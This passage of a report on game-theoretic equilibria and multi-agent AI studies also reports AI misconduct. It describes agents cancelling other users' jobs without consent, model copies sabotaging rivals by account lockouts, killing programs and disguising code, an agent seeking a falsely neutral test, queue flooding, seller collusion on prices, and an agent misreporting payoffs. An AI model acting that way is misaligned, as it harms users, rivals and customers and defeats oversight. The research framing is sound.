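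The programme has one unknown for every joint action, so thirty agents with two actions each give 2³⁰ unknowns, about a billion. Games with many agents often have a short description, such as a road map and some delay functions. Efficient methods can find some coarse correlated equilibrium of such games, but Liu and colleagues show that finding the one with the highest welfare is NP-hard in several standard classes, including congestion, scheduling and facility location games.

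In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator's instructions work no better than an announcement, so the programme returns mutual defection.

### Repeated games with two players and with three

When patient agents play repeatedly, they can sustain a good mix of outcomes by threatening to hold any deviator to its minimax payoff, as in the folk theorem. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) turns this into an efficient algorithm for two players. Each player has only one opponent to punish it, so the harshest punishment is the solution of a zero-sum game, which a linear programme can find. Another linear programme finds the mix with the highest total payoff that gives each player at least its minimax payoff.

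With three players, two have to punish the third while randomising independently, so the problem again involves products of probabilities. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs et al., 2010) proves that finding any equilibrium of a repeated game with three players is as hard as finding one in a one-shot game with two. The folk theorem still holds, so good equilibria exist, but there is probably no efficient general method for finding them. If the two punishers could secretly coordinate their moves, they would act as a single player and the problem would be easy again.

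### Stochastic games

For one-shot games, giving up independence makes equilibria easy to compute. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that this does not carry over to stochastic games when strategies depend only on the current state. Even an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium is then PPAD-hard to find, with only two players who take turns and a fixed discount factor. (If the equilibrium condition has to hold only from the start of play, and not from every state, the proof relies on an unproven conjecture.)

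When players take turns, only one of them acts in each state, so a mediator has nothing to correlate and the problem is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. This difficulty does not depend on turn-taking. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for games in which both players act in every state, each has two actions, and one player alone controls how the state changes.

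The problem becomes tractable if strategies may also depend on how many stages have passed. One can fix a horizon, solve the last stage as a one-shot game, add the resulting values to the payoffs of the stage before, and work back to the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, stages after the 46th carry less than 1% of the total weight, so the horizon need not be long. Daskalakis and colleagues also give a learning algorithm for agents that don't know the payoffs or the odds in advance. It needs an amount of play that grows only in proportion to the number of agents, but it requires a shared source of randomness.

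Working backwards finds an equilibrium, but it can be the worst one. In the last stage of the game of Rich and Poor with a discount factor of 0.8, both agents defect in Rich, which gives each 1, and they get nothing in Poor. One stage earlier, staying in Rich is worth only 0.8 to an agent, less than the extra point from defecting. It is never worth more at any earlier stage, so the method returns permanent defection, with welfare of about 4.3 instead of 20. Cooperation is an equilibrium at every stage if the calculation instead starts from the assumption that Rich will be worth 10 and Poor 6.67 after the horizon, but this requires already knowing the values of the good equilibrium.

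Results on the speed of learning have the same limitation. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025) shows that agents who learn separately can approach a coarse correlated equilibrium with an error that shrinks like (log T)/T over T rounds. The guarantee does not favour equilibria with high welfare.

Requiring a particular payoff can make the problem undecidable. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Simple Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2009) studies games in which players, and sometimes chance, move play around a finite graph. It shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every such game, whether there is a pure-strategy equilibrium in which a particular player wins with certainty. The question remains undecidable when each strategy may use only finite memory, as long as there is no limit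 on how much. Restricting players to strategies that depend only on the current position makes the question decidable, but still NP-hard.

### Learning the best equilibrium from one-bit signals

Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, address the choice of equilibrium directly. Their agents see the state and their own payoffs, but not one another's actions or payoffs. Learning proceeds in phases:

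1. Each agent picks at random one action for every state and follows this strategy for a fixed number of stages, with occasional random actions to gather information.
2. It estimates how much the strategy earns, and how much its best reply to the others would have earned.
3. If the strategy falls short of the best reply by more than the agent's tolerance, the agent broadcasts "discontent". Otherwise it broadcasts "content" with probability ξ^(C − U), and "discontent" the rest of the time. Here U is its estimated payoff, C is a number at least as high as any payoff it could get, and ξ is a constant between 0 and 1 that all agents share.
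4. If every agent broadcasts "content", each adds one to a counter for the strategy it has just used.

After enough phases, each agent commits to its strategy with the highest count.

Under the rule in step 3, the bits carry information about total welfare. The agents randomise independently, so the probability that they are all content is the product of their separate probabilities. The exponents of ξ add, giving ξ raised to the sum of the C's minus social welfare. The agents are never all content with an outcome that is not an equilibrium (within the tolerance), and among equilibria, they are all content more often when welfare is higher.

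In Rich and Poor, each agent has two such strategies, cooperating or defecting whenever the state is Rich. With C = 10 and ξ = 0.8, and ignoring estimation errors and occasional random actions, each agent gets 10 and is certain to be content when both cooperate. When both defect, each gets 2.14 and is content with probability 0.8^7.86, or about 0.17, so both are content about 3% of the time. In 1,000 phases, each pair of strategies comes up about 250 times. Both agents are therefore content in about 250 phases of mutual cooperation and seven or eight of mutual defection, so they commit to cooperating.

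Kiremitci and colleagues show that, over T stages, expected welfare falls short of the best equilibrium's by at most C₁ + C₂ log T + C₃εT, where ε is the rate of random actions during exploration. The last term grows in proportion to T, although they describe the growth as logarithmic. This term arises because agents judge their strategies while the others are still experimenting, so they may commit to a slightly worse equilibrium and lose a little welfare at every stage.

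The guarantee needs several assumptions. At least one equilibrium in which no agent randomises must exist within the agents' tolerances. One such equilibrium must be strictly the best, because agents that can't see one another's actions might otherwise commit to parts of different equilibria. Each phase must be long enough for accurate estimates. Each agent must be able to reach all the others reliably. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (Kiremitci and Sayin, 2026) relaxes this last condition for one-shot games by having agents pass tables of past signals to whichever neighbours they can currently reach.

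The algorithm is also subject to the hardness results, because it searches by trying strategies at random. The test games had three agents, three states and three actions, which gives 19,683 joint strategies. The agents explored for a million phases of 200 or 250 stages each, so they tried each joint strategy about 50 times. Average welfare over 50 runs came close to the best possible. But the earlier example with 20 states has about a trillion joint strategies, too many to try even once each. Kiremitci and colleagues suggest restricting the agents to a smaller class of strategies, though this could exclude the best equilibrium.

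### What one deviating agent can do

The one-bit algorithm assumes that every agent follows it. In *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, Shah and Marden (2026) examine what happens when one agent does not. They study repeated one-shot games where agents see only their own actions and payoffs and can't communicate. They start from an older algorithm in which each agent is privately content or discontent. Content agents mostly repeat their action, discontent agents try actions at random, and higher payoffs make an agent more likely to become content. If everyone follows this algorithm, play settles on the social optimum in any game where every group of agents can affect the payoff of someone outside it.

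The main example is a prisoner's dilemma that pays each agent 0.5 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0.8 and the other gets 0. If one agent is faulty and always cooperates, the other learns to defect. If one agent acts at random, the other never settles on a strategy.

An agent can also exploit the algorithm by feeding it false payoffs. Suppose Row follows the algorithm but enters 0.9 instead of 0.8, 0.02 instead of 0.5 and 0.01 instead of 0.2. The highest total is now 0.9, when Row defects and Column cooperates, while mutual cooperation totals only 0.52. The algorithm therefore settles on the first outcome, and Row's true payoff is 0.8 instead of 0.5. Column can't detect this because it sees only its own payoffs. The same trick works against every algorithm of this kind that reaches the social optimum whenever all agents follow it, so Shah and Marden conclude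 that none of them gives agents a reason to comply in every game.

Part of this is unsurprising, because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the dilemma, so an agent can gain by leaving it. The one-bit algorithm is safer in this respect because, with a small tolerance, it selects only outcomes that no agent can gain much by leaving. Its agents also communicate, which Shah and Marden suggest may help.

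An agent can still influence which equilibrium the others accept. Kiremitci and colleagues note that an agent using a smaller ξ than the rest gives its own payoff more weight. In the game with two boats, suppose Column gets 6 instead of 5 when it pushes alone. The best Nash equilibrium then has Column pushing, for a total of 7. If Column uses ξ = 0.8 and Row secretly uses 0.64, Row's payoff counts twice, because 0.64 = 0.8². Row pushing alone now scores 2 × 5 + 1 = 11 and Column pushing alone scores 2 × 1 + 6 = 8, so the agents settle on the equilibrium Row prefers and welfare falls to 6. A faulty agent that always broadcasts "discontent" can do more damage, because no strategy ever gets unanimous approval and the others learn nothing about which one to choose.

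### Tolerating small incentives to deviate

Agents may stay in an arrangement even if they could gain slightly by leaving, for example because switching takes effort. Liu and colleagues measure how much welfare this makes possible with an exploitability–welfare frontier, which gives the highest welfare attainable at each level of exploitability. An arrangement's exploitability is the most that any agent could gain on average by switching to a fixed action before the mediator's draw. When exploitability is zero, the highest attainable welfare is that of the best coarse correlated equilibrium.

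Their prisoner's dilemma pays 0.6 each for mutual cooperation, 0.2 each for mutual defection, and 1 and 0 when one agent defects alone. Suppose both agents cooperate with probability a, exactly one cooperates with probability b (each agent equally often), and both defect the rest of the time. An agent that always defected instead would gain 0.4 whenever both were meant to cooperate, and 0.2 whenever it was meant to cooperate alone. Its average gain is therefore 0.4a + 0.1b, while welfare is 0.4 + 0.8a + 0.6b. Maximising welfare for each permitted gain produces the frontier:

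| Permitted gain from deviating | Best arrangement | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both defect | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | Half the time both defect, half the time one cooperates | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | A coin toss decides who cooperates | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | Half the time a coin toss, half the time both cooperate | 1.10 |
| 0.40 | Both cooperate | 1.20 |

A tolerance of 0.1 closes three quarters of the welfare gap, and closing the rest takes another 0.3. Liu and colleagues prove that the frontier never gets steeper as the tolerance rises, because blending two arrangements gives the average of their welfare and at most the average of their exploitability. Its initial steepness depends on the game. In this report's first prisoner's dilemma, each extra point of tolerance adds two points of welfare up to mutual cooperation. In the stag hunt, tolerance adds nothing because the best equilibrium is already optimal.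 When all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a tolerance of ε guarantees only a fraction ε of the optimal welfare, so a tolerance of 0.1 guarantees 10%.

For a small game, each point on the frontier solves a linear programme like the one for the boats. For large games, Liu and colleagues give an algorithm that is efficient if each agent's payoff depends on only a few other agents and these dependencies form a nearly tree-like network.

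The frontier measures temptation before the agents know what the mediator has drawn, so it can make an arrangement look more stable than it is. In the coin-toss arrangement, an agent gains 0.1 on average by always defecting. But an agent that has lost the toss knows the other will defect, and gains 0.2 by defecting too.

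## What AI agents do when they share resources

The agents in the theory either maximise their payoffs or follow a known learning rule. AI agents built on language models do neither reliably, so a group of them may do badly for either of two reasons. Each agent may be doing the best it can for its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, in which case the loss comes from the game, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Or the agents may be making mistakes that hurt their own principals too, such as missing a message or waiting while a shared budget runs out. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) makes a related distinction between failures of control, where an agent does not act on its principal's preferences, and failures of cooperation, where the agents work badly together.

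If one agent could have got more for its principal by acting differently while the others acted as before, the outcome was not a Nash equilibrium, and at least part of the loss came from mistakes. Distinguishing mistakes from a bad equilibrium matters because more capable models should make fewer mistakes but may also reach a bad equilibrium faster.

Early experiments leave it partly open whether poor outcomes come from the agents' incentives or from their lack of skill. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, to train pairs of agents to gather apples on a grid. Each agent could also fire a beam that put the other out of play for a while, and agents learned to fire more when apples were scarce. Training rewarded each agent only for its own apples, so this looks like an equilibrium effect. GovSim, a simulation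 from 2024, gave language models a shared resource such as a lake full of fish and let them talk between harvests. Even the best model of the time kept the resource going in only about half of its runs. These collapses could also be an equilibrium effect, since an agent that expects the others to empty the lake has little reason to hold back, or they could happen because the agents can't work out a sustainable catch.

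### One agent for everyone, or one agent each

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared two ways of serving several people who share a resource. In one, a single agent called the coordinator receives everybody's requests. In the other, each person has a separate agent, and the agents can message one another. They used 77 scenarios, 74 of which make up a benchmark called MAMUBench, and tested up to five models in each situation: Qwen3.8-max, two versions of GPT-5.6 (sol and terra), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The scenarios cover four situations:

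- Researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, which is too small for all their jobs.
- Four programmers share one or two test machines and want their changes merged before a release deadline.
- Patients need urgent appointments at a clinic whose calendar is full.
- Groups of 4, 8 or 16 people share a meal order or a booking, and one of them has a particular request.

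For the two Claude models, the average results were:

| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Share of the best possible job value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Test machines | Share of the best possible release value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
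| Order or booking | The request honoured | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

In a third arrangement, the separate agents could not send messages, and their performance collapsed in two of the four situations. In the token budget situation, these teams reached 7% of the optimum with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. But at the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without messages than with them (81% against 69.5% on the runs available for both arrangements), probably because the agents could still read one another's notes in patients' records.

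These gaps are differences between two kinds of observed behaviour, whereas the price of anarchy compares an equilibrium with the social optimum. The coordinator, a single agent that handles everything, itself falls well short of the optimum. With the token budget, Opus 5 loses 36 percentage points with a coordinator and another 34 when each user has a separate agent. For Sonnet 5, the figures are 68 and 20, so most of its shortfall does not come from using separate agents. A team can also beat the coordinator, as some did after Paliskara and colleagues changed the teams' instructions, whereas no equilibrium can beat the social optimum.

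The optimum depends on weights the researchers gave to each user's jobs. The agents never saw these weights and had to infer priorities from what the users wrote.

### A budget that runs out while agents wait

In one of the token-budget scenarios, Nadia has 40 jobs that executives need for a launch decision. Viktor has 10 runs for a paper, Omar has 40 routine checks, and Rosa has a two-stage build that can wait until Friday. Together they need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million, enough for all of Nadia's jobs and half of Viktor's runs.

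Every job starts automatically, so an agent has to stop some of them to keep the budget from running out early. The jobs begin with 160 workers in total, and each worker uses 2,000 tokens a minute. If no agent acts, the budget lasts a little over five hours. The jobs need 15 hours, so nearly all of them stop about a third of the way through, and the money spent on them produces nothing.

Doing nothing is not an equilibrium, even for an agent that cares only about Nadia and leaves everyone else's jobs alone. It could pause 20 of her jobs and give the other 20 four workers each instead of one. If four workers finish a job four times as fast, those 20 jobs take 3 hours 45 minutes. The budget would then last 4 hours 10 minutes, so half of her jobs would finish instead of none. The agents' interests also conflict here, because if all four tried this they would race one another for the same tokens,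 but an agent that lets the budget run out has still failed its own user.

As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever took any action fell from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5. Larger teams also scored lower, and their lower scores were most closely associated with spending on jobs that never finished. Teams of different sizes faced different scenarios, so team size may not explain all of the decline. Paliskara and colleagues also had to exclude about a fifth of the Opus 5 team runs because of errors at the model's provider.

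Some agents did act aggressively. The scheduler lets any user cancel any job, and the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run on average, and Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 also judged whether the owners had consented, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, presumably because cancelling a job frees tokens for something else. This suggests that selfishness was not the main problem, though the owner of a cancelled job may still have good reason to object.

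Adding a team lead, an agent that directs the others and has no jobs of its own, raised scores for teams of every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. In teams of four and eight, a lead explicitly told to rank jobs by value per unit of resource did better than the coordinator. However, the comparison favors the leads, because they were told to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

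### When instructions were enough

An announcement can resolve miscoordination, but it should have no effect on self-interested agents in a prisoner's dilemma. The programmers' scenarios come close to an experiment on this point. In the hardest one, four changes to the software need 130 minutes on a single test machine, and the release closes after 105 minutes, so one change has to wait. Teams tended to merge changes in an order that had little to do with their value. Paliskara and colleagues then tried several remedies, with these results as a share of the best possible release value:

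| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead that has no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team whose agents know the release manager's priorities | 97% | 67% |
| The same, with the last change ruled out from the start | 83% | 95% |
| Lead and agents know the priorities, and the lead rules out the last change | 95% | 96% |

Each of the last three rows is based on at most five runs, so the differences between them mean little. But a simple list of priorities was enough to bring the Opus 5 team close to the best release, without changing what each user stood to gain. A lead without such a list made the results worse.

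The users' interests can still conflict. The owner of the last change wants it merged, and the queue is first-come, first-served, so an agent that served only this owner would use the test machine anyway. The agents gave way because their instructions already asked them to land the most valuable set of changes and let the least important slip. In this experiment, one author wrote the instructions for all the agents. Users who write their own may leave out that request, and the announcement might then have much less effect.

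At the clinic, teams lost welfare because agents too rarely moved routine appointments to make room for urgent patients. Clinic policy allows this, and an agent acting only for the urgent patient would do it at once, but Opus 5 agents often booked that patient for a later day instead. These later bookings accounted for 75% of the patients they failed when each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, and 57% when the facts came in over several calls to different agents. In 80% of the failures with scattered facts, some agent had all the facts by the end of the run, so missing information was usually not the reason.

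The researchers gave the agents new instructions not to pass urgent patients on to any alternative, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5, exceeding the coordinator's rate for both models. The coordinator did not receive these instructions and might have improved too. The original gap between coordinator and team may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers screened scenarios during development so that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed about 80% of the time.

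### Failures with nothing to fight over

The clearest evidence of incompetence comes from cases where helping would not make the other agents' users worse off, as in some of the group orders. In one, four colleagues have $92 for dinner. Darius has coeliac disease, and his notes ask the group not to spend the shared budget on expensive gluten-free dishes for him. He would rather have two cheap side dishes so that the others can eat properly. Doing what he asks costs $91.90 in total and leaves the others better off than if he had a full meal.

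No agent's user gains by ignoring a request like this, yet Claude teams honoured fewer than half of the requests across the 25 scenarios. Some of these requests concerned safety or required others to give something up. In 94% to 99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order or made the booking. But messages arrive only between an agent's turns, and the request reached that agent before it acted in only 47% to 67% of the runs. The agent honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when it had arrived by then, compared with 19% to 36% when it had not.

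The most effective fix was a small change to the ordering software. It refused to accept an order while the agent placing it had unread messages. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with and without this check:

| Share of failed runs that succeed when repeated | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order while messages are unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |
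| The same, plus notes on each item and a sign-off from each agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Repeating a failed run unchanged often works, so the first row is the right baseline. House rules in the agents' instructions helped less. In new runs of all the scenarios, they raised the share of requests honoured from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5. Agents given these rules still often changed other people's items without asking. Even when agents had read the request, they failed to honour it in about a third of runs or more, so late messages cannot explain all the failures.

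Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a test with no conflict. Four agents discuss two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then vote. The facts they all know favour the worse option, but each agent also knows something the others don't, and together these private facts show which option is better. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5, the strongest model in the test, did so about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%. Four agents voting by coin toss would give the better option a majority 31% of the time, since two votes each is a tie.

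In tests of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on CooperBench, a benchmark of 652 programming tasks, pairs of agents completed only 25% of tasks, roughly half the success rate of one agent doing both parts of the work. The benchmark's analysis attributes 42% of failures to wrong expectations about the partner, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication. Agents used up to a fifth of their budget on messages, which reduced clashes between their edits but did not reduce failures. On customer-service tasks for telecom, airline and retail companies, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) found a single agent cheaper and more accurate than a team in 11 of the 12 comparisons that included costs. Quadrupling the budget of teams built on one Gemini model narrowed their gap with the single agent from 27 to 22 percentage points in telecom and from 24 to 16 in airlines.

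Teams do better when the work divides easily. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found about as many flaws per token in the projects' core code as agents working separately, and they found many others outside it. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that teams with a common goal can accomplish more than single agents, though with more ethical lapses. Agents' dependence on one another's work seems to cause more trouble than the number of agents.

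### Flooded queues and turf wars

A different experiment at Anthropic produced a result closer to an equilibrium loss. Agents had to get jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Flooding a shared system with requests can be a best reply. Suppose the system picks requests at random and doesn't penalize senders for extra ones. An agent that sends a tenth of all requests then gets about a tenth of the slots, so each agent gains by sending more, whatever the others do. If they all send as many as they can, their shares are the same as if they had all sent few, but the system has to handle millions of requests. A limit on requests per agent would help, but better judgement by one agent would not, since that agent would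 only lose its share.

The evidence for this reading is thin, however. Anthropic reports figures for one run and does not say how many jobs the system would have accepted without the flood, so nobody can calculate the welfare gap. Anthropic itself emphasises that copies of a model tend to act alike. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their first piece of work the same name, and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same moment. Similar agents may flood a queue because each has the same first idea, without any calculation about the others. (Acting alike can also help agents at other people's expense, as in Anthropic's pricing experiments, where sellers kept prices high.)

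Anthropic also deliberately created a conflict. Three copies of a model were told to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. At most one could succeed. In all the models tested, agents began to sabotage one another. They locked rivals out of their accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rivals' programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

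Every model faced the same conflict, but the outcomes differed. Mythos 5 agents agreed on a truce in 98% of 120 runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without any settlement, so the incompatible orders alone don't explain the sabotage. Greater capability didn't reliably prevent hostile behaviour either, because Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before making peace. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a speed contest between the three languages, and the losers gave up their users' instructions. One agent looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

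### More sophisticated agents under scarcity

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studies seven agents that compete for a resource with room for C of them, where C runs from 1 to 6. In each round, an agent either tries to use the resource or holds back. If at most C agents try, those that tried score +1 and the rest score −1. If more than C try, the system overloads and the scores are reversed.

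Johnson compared populations of increasing sophistication, starting with agents that tossed a coin. More advanced populations combined different language models, adjusted their behaviour after wins and losses, and finally formed groups of like-minded agents, which Johnson calls tribes. When there was room for fewer than about half of the agents, the coin-tossers overloaded the system least. When there was room for more than about 60%, the most sophisticated populations almost never overloaded it. Tribes reduced overload when capacity was scarce but increased it when capacity was plentiful. With 15 agents, tribes lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for 40% of them and raised it by 8.9 points when there was room for 67%.

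The language models in this study are small (124 to 410 million parameters) and do not choose an action. Each sees how many agents tried in recent rounds and predicts the next number. Outside code turns this prediction into a probability f that demand will stay within capacity. The agent then tries with probability

pf + (1 − p)(1 − f),

where p is its disposition. An agent with p = 1 follows the forecast, and one with p = 0 does the opposite.

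If there is room for one agent and f is 0.1 for every model, followers try 10% of the time and contrarians try 90% of the time. Johnson's agents usually split into three followers or near-followers, three contrarians and a loner, so the contrarians alone can overload the system. When the agents formed tribes and there was room for only one agent, the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds.

This is not an equilibrium. If three contrarians try, any one of them could score +1 instead of −1 by holding back, because the other two would still overload the system. The loss comes from a rule that adapts badly, and agents that chose their best reply would not keep following it.

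Johnson points out that followers won 84.2% of the time while the system was failing. But the system had room in only 8.5% of rounds, so nearly all of those wins came from staying away from an overloaded resource. The total score can also be higher when the system overloads. With room for one agent, it is −5 when exactly one agent tries and succeeds, but +3 when two try and overload the system. Overload may be disastrous for hospital patients whose monitors share a radio channel, but the agents' payoffs don't include harm to patients.

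The comparison with coin-tossing also needs care, because setting the coin correctly requires knowing both the capacity, C, and the number of agents. The other agents know neither, although the outside code uses C to process their forecasts. The coin comes up "try" with probability C/7, so average demand matches capacity, and the system overloads in 26% of rounds when there is room for one agent and in 32% when there is room for two. Johnson's advice that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should run identical cheap software therefore works only if somebody sets the coin correctly. The overload rate also doesn't count unused capacity. Tribes with room for five or six agents still send only three or four on average.

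Johnson cites a separate experiment in which larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse than small ones in the same game. If this result holds up, making models larger is not enough to solve the problem.

### Hundreds of agents in social dilemmas

Language models behave more as game theory predicts when a situation looks like a game. *The Multi-Agent Minefield* compared stories, such as one about a climate summit, with versions that stated the payoffs as numbers. Stating the payoffs as numbers raised the rate of Nash equilibrium play by 6.2% and lowered the rate at which models reached the highest total payoff by 4.1%. These shifts are small, but they suggest that some of the cooperation in other experiments depends on models not treating the situation as a game.

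Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, used explicit games on a large scale. They asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that favours the group. This gave 9,216 programs, which could play in groups of up to 256 without further calls to the models. The players are anonymous, can't communicate, and see only how many others cooperated in the previous round. Each game has 20 rounds:

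- In the public goods game, each contribution doubles in value and everyone shares it equally. A player who keeps its contribution has one point more to start with.
- In the collective risk game, everyone gets 2 points if at least half of the players contribute, and a player who doesn't contribute gets an extra point either way.
- In the common pool game, players harvest a stock that recovers fully if everyone shows restraint, but disappears for good if everyone harvests intensively in the same round.

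The price of anarchy is easy to work out for these games. With four players, everyone defecting in every round is an equilibrium in all three. In the first two games, this is also the worst equilibrium, because a player can always secure at least 1 point a round by defecting. In the common pool game, if everyone defects, each player gets 4 points in the first round and nothing afterwards, the lowest total the game allows. A player who held back alone would not gain, because it would get 2 points in the first round and at most about 1.4 more from what grew back. The best plan gives each player 42 points over the 20 rounds.

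Willis and colleagues report welfare on a different scale, on which 0 is the lowest total that any behaviour could produce and 1 is the highest. Universal defection with four players looks quite different on the two measures:

| Game | Price of anarchy | Score on the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 0.50 | 0 |
| Collective risk | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Common pool | 0.10 | 0 |

A score near 0 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that players lose nearly everything. Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change the scores, which makes games easier to compare in that respect. But a reader who mistook the scores for prices of anarchy would think the public goods game is as damaging as the common pool game, where defectors lose 90% of what they could have had.

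The scale also shows losses that selfishness doesn't cause. In the collective risk game, only two of the four players need to contribute. If all four do, they get 8 points a round instead of a possible 10, for a score of 0.71. To do better, anonymous players have to work out which of them should stop contributing, and if too many stop, everyone loses the benefit. When every program in a group is meant to favour the group, low welfare reflects poor strategy or miscoordination. Willis and colleagues found large differences between the three models when each model's programs played among themselves.

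In a further simulation, 512 users tended to copy the choices of users with higher payoffs. A user could copy another's model and choose between a selfish and a group-minded prompt, but couldn't see the program itself. In larger groups, the population moved towards selfish programs and low welfare. This is the clearest case of an equilibrium loss among these studies, because users abandoned cooperation when they saw that selfish users got higher payoffs.

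Group size matters partly because players in a public goods game gain more from free-riding in larger groups, as the selfishness level showed. Here, contributing lowers a player's own payoff by half a point in a group of four and by 0.97 points in a group of 64. Cooperators can still get ahead if they land in groups with many other cooperators, but chance matters much less in large groups. If half of the population cooperates, the share of cooperators typically varies by about 25 percentage points between random groups of four, but by only 6 percentage points between groups of 64. A program that stops cooperating when others defect also deters defection less in large groups, because one defector among 64 barely changes the count that the players see.

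Willis and colleagues use the simulation to describe where this kind of imitation leads, not to forecast how fast real users would get there. They also used small models with little reasoning effort to limit costs. But more careful reasoning would not remove the incentive to defect, since defection is the better reply in the public goods game.

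## Markets of AI agents and whose welfare is counted

People usually benefit when the agents serving them cooperate over a shared token budget or test machine. But cooperation between agents that sell things can mean high prices, and the sum of payoffs used to measure social welfare may exclude the customers who pay those prices. Whether an equilibrium in such a market is socially sub-optimal therefore depends on whose payoffs are included.

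### One market, several sums

The two firms from the discussion of moving in turn have no production costs and sell at a price of 1 − Q, where Q is their total output. If one firm produces q, the other earns most by producing (1 − q)/2, so in equilibrium each produces 1/3 and the price is 1/3. Their joint profit, Q(1 − Q), is 2/9, which is 8/9 of the 1/4 they could earn by producing 1/2 in total.

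Buyers also benefit from the market. A buyer willing to pay up to 0.8 who pays 1/3 is better off by about 0.47, and these gains add up to Q²/2 over all buyers. Profits and buyers' gains together come to Q − Q²/2, which reaches its maximum of 1/2 when the product is free and Q is 1. The equilibrium yields 4/9, which is 8/9 of that maximum. The ratio is the same when only profits are counted, but this is a coincidence, since with three firms the equilibrium yields 75% of the sellers' best profit and 94% of the best total.

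| | Price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gains | Total | Share of sellers' best profit | Share of best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms compete on price | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0% | 100% |
| Firms compete on quantity | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.444 | 89% | 89% |
| Cartel | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 100% | 75% |

In the first row, the firms choose prices instead of quantities (Bertrand competition), and each undercuts the other until the price equals the cost. The price of anarchy is 0 if only the sellers' welfare is counted and 1 if everyone's is. The cartel maximizes the sellers' welfare but reduces total welfare to 3/4 of its maximum.

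Keeping to the cartel is a social dilemma for the sellers. If one firm produces its cartel share of 1/4, the other earns 0.141 by producing 3/8 but only 0.125 by keeping to the agreement. The cartel therefore fails in a single round, which is good for buyers. In a repeated game, the threat of permanent competition is enough to sustain the cartel if the discount factor is at least 9/17, or about 0.53. Buyers are then worse off because the sellers have the same memory and patience that let agents escape the prisoner's dilemma.

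When firms delegate decisions to AI agents, social welfare can be the sum of the agents' own scores, their principals' profits, or the payoffs of everyone affected. An outcome that is best by one of these measures can be the worst by another. For example, if each firm leaves its sales to an agent and scores it on units sold, the agents' total score is highest when the price is zero, and their principals then earn nothing. If the agents instead pursue their principals' profits, the first two measures agree, but neither includes a buyer who has no agent in the game.

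### Agents that avoid price wars

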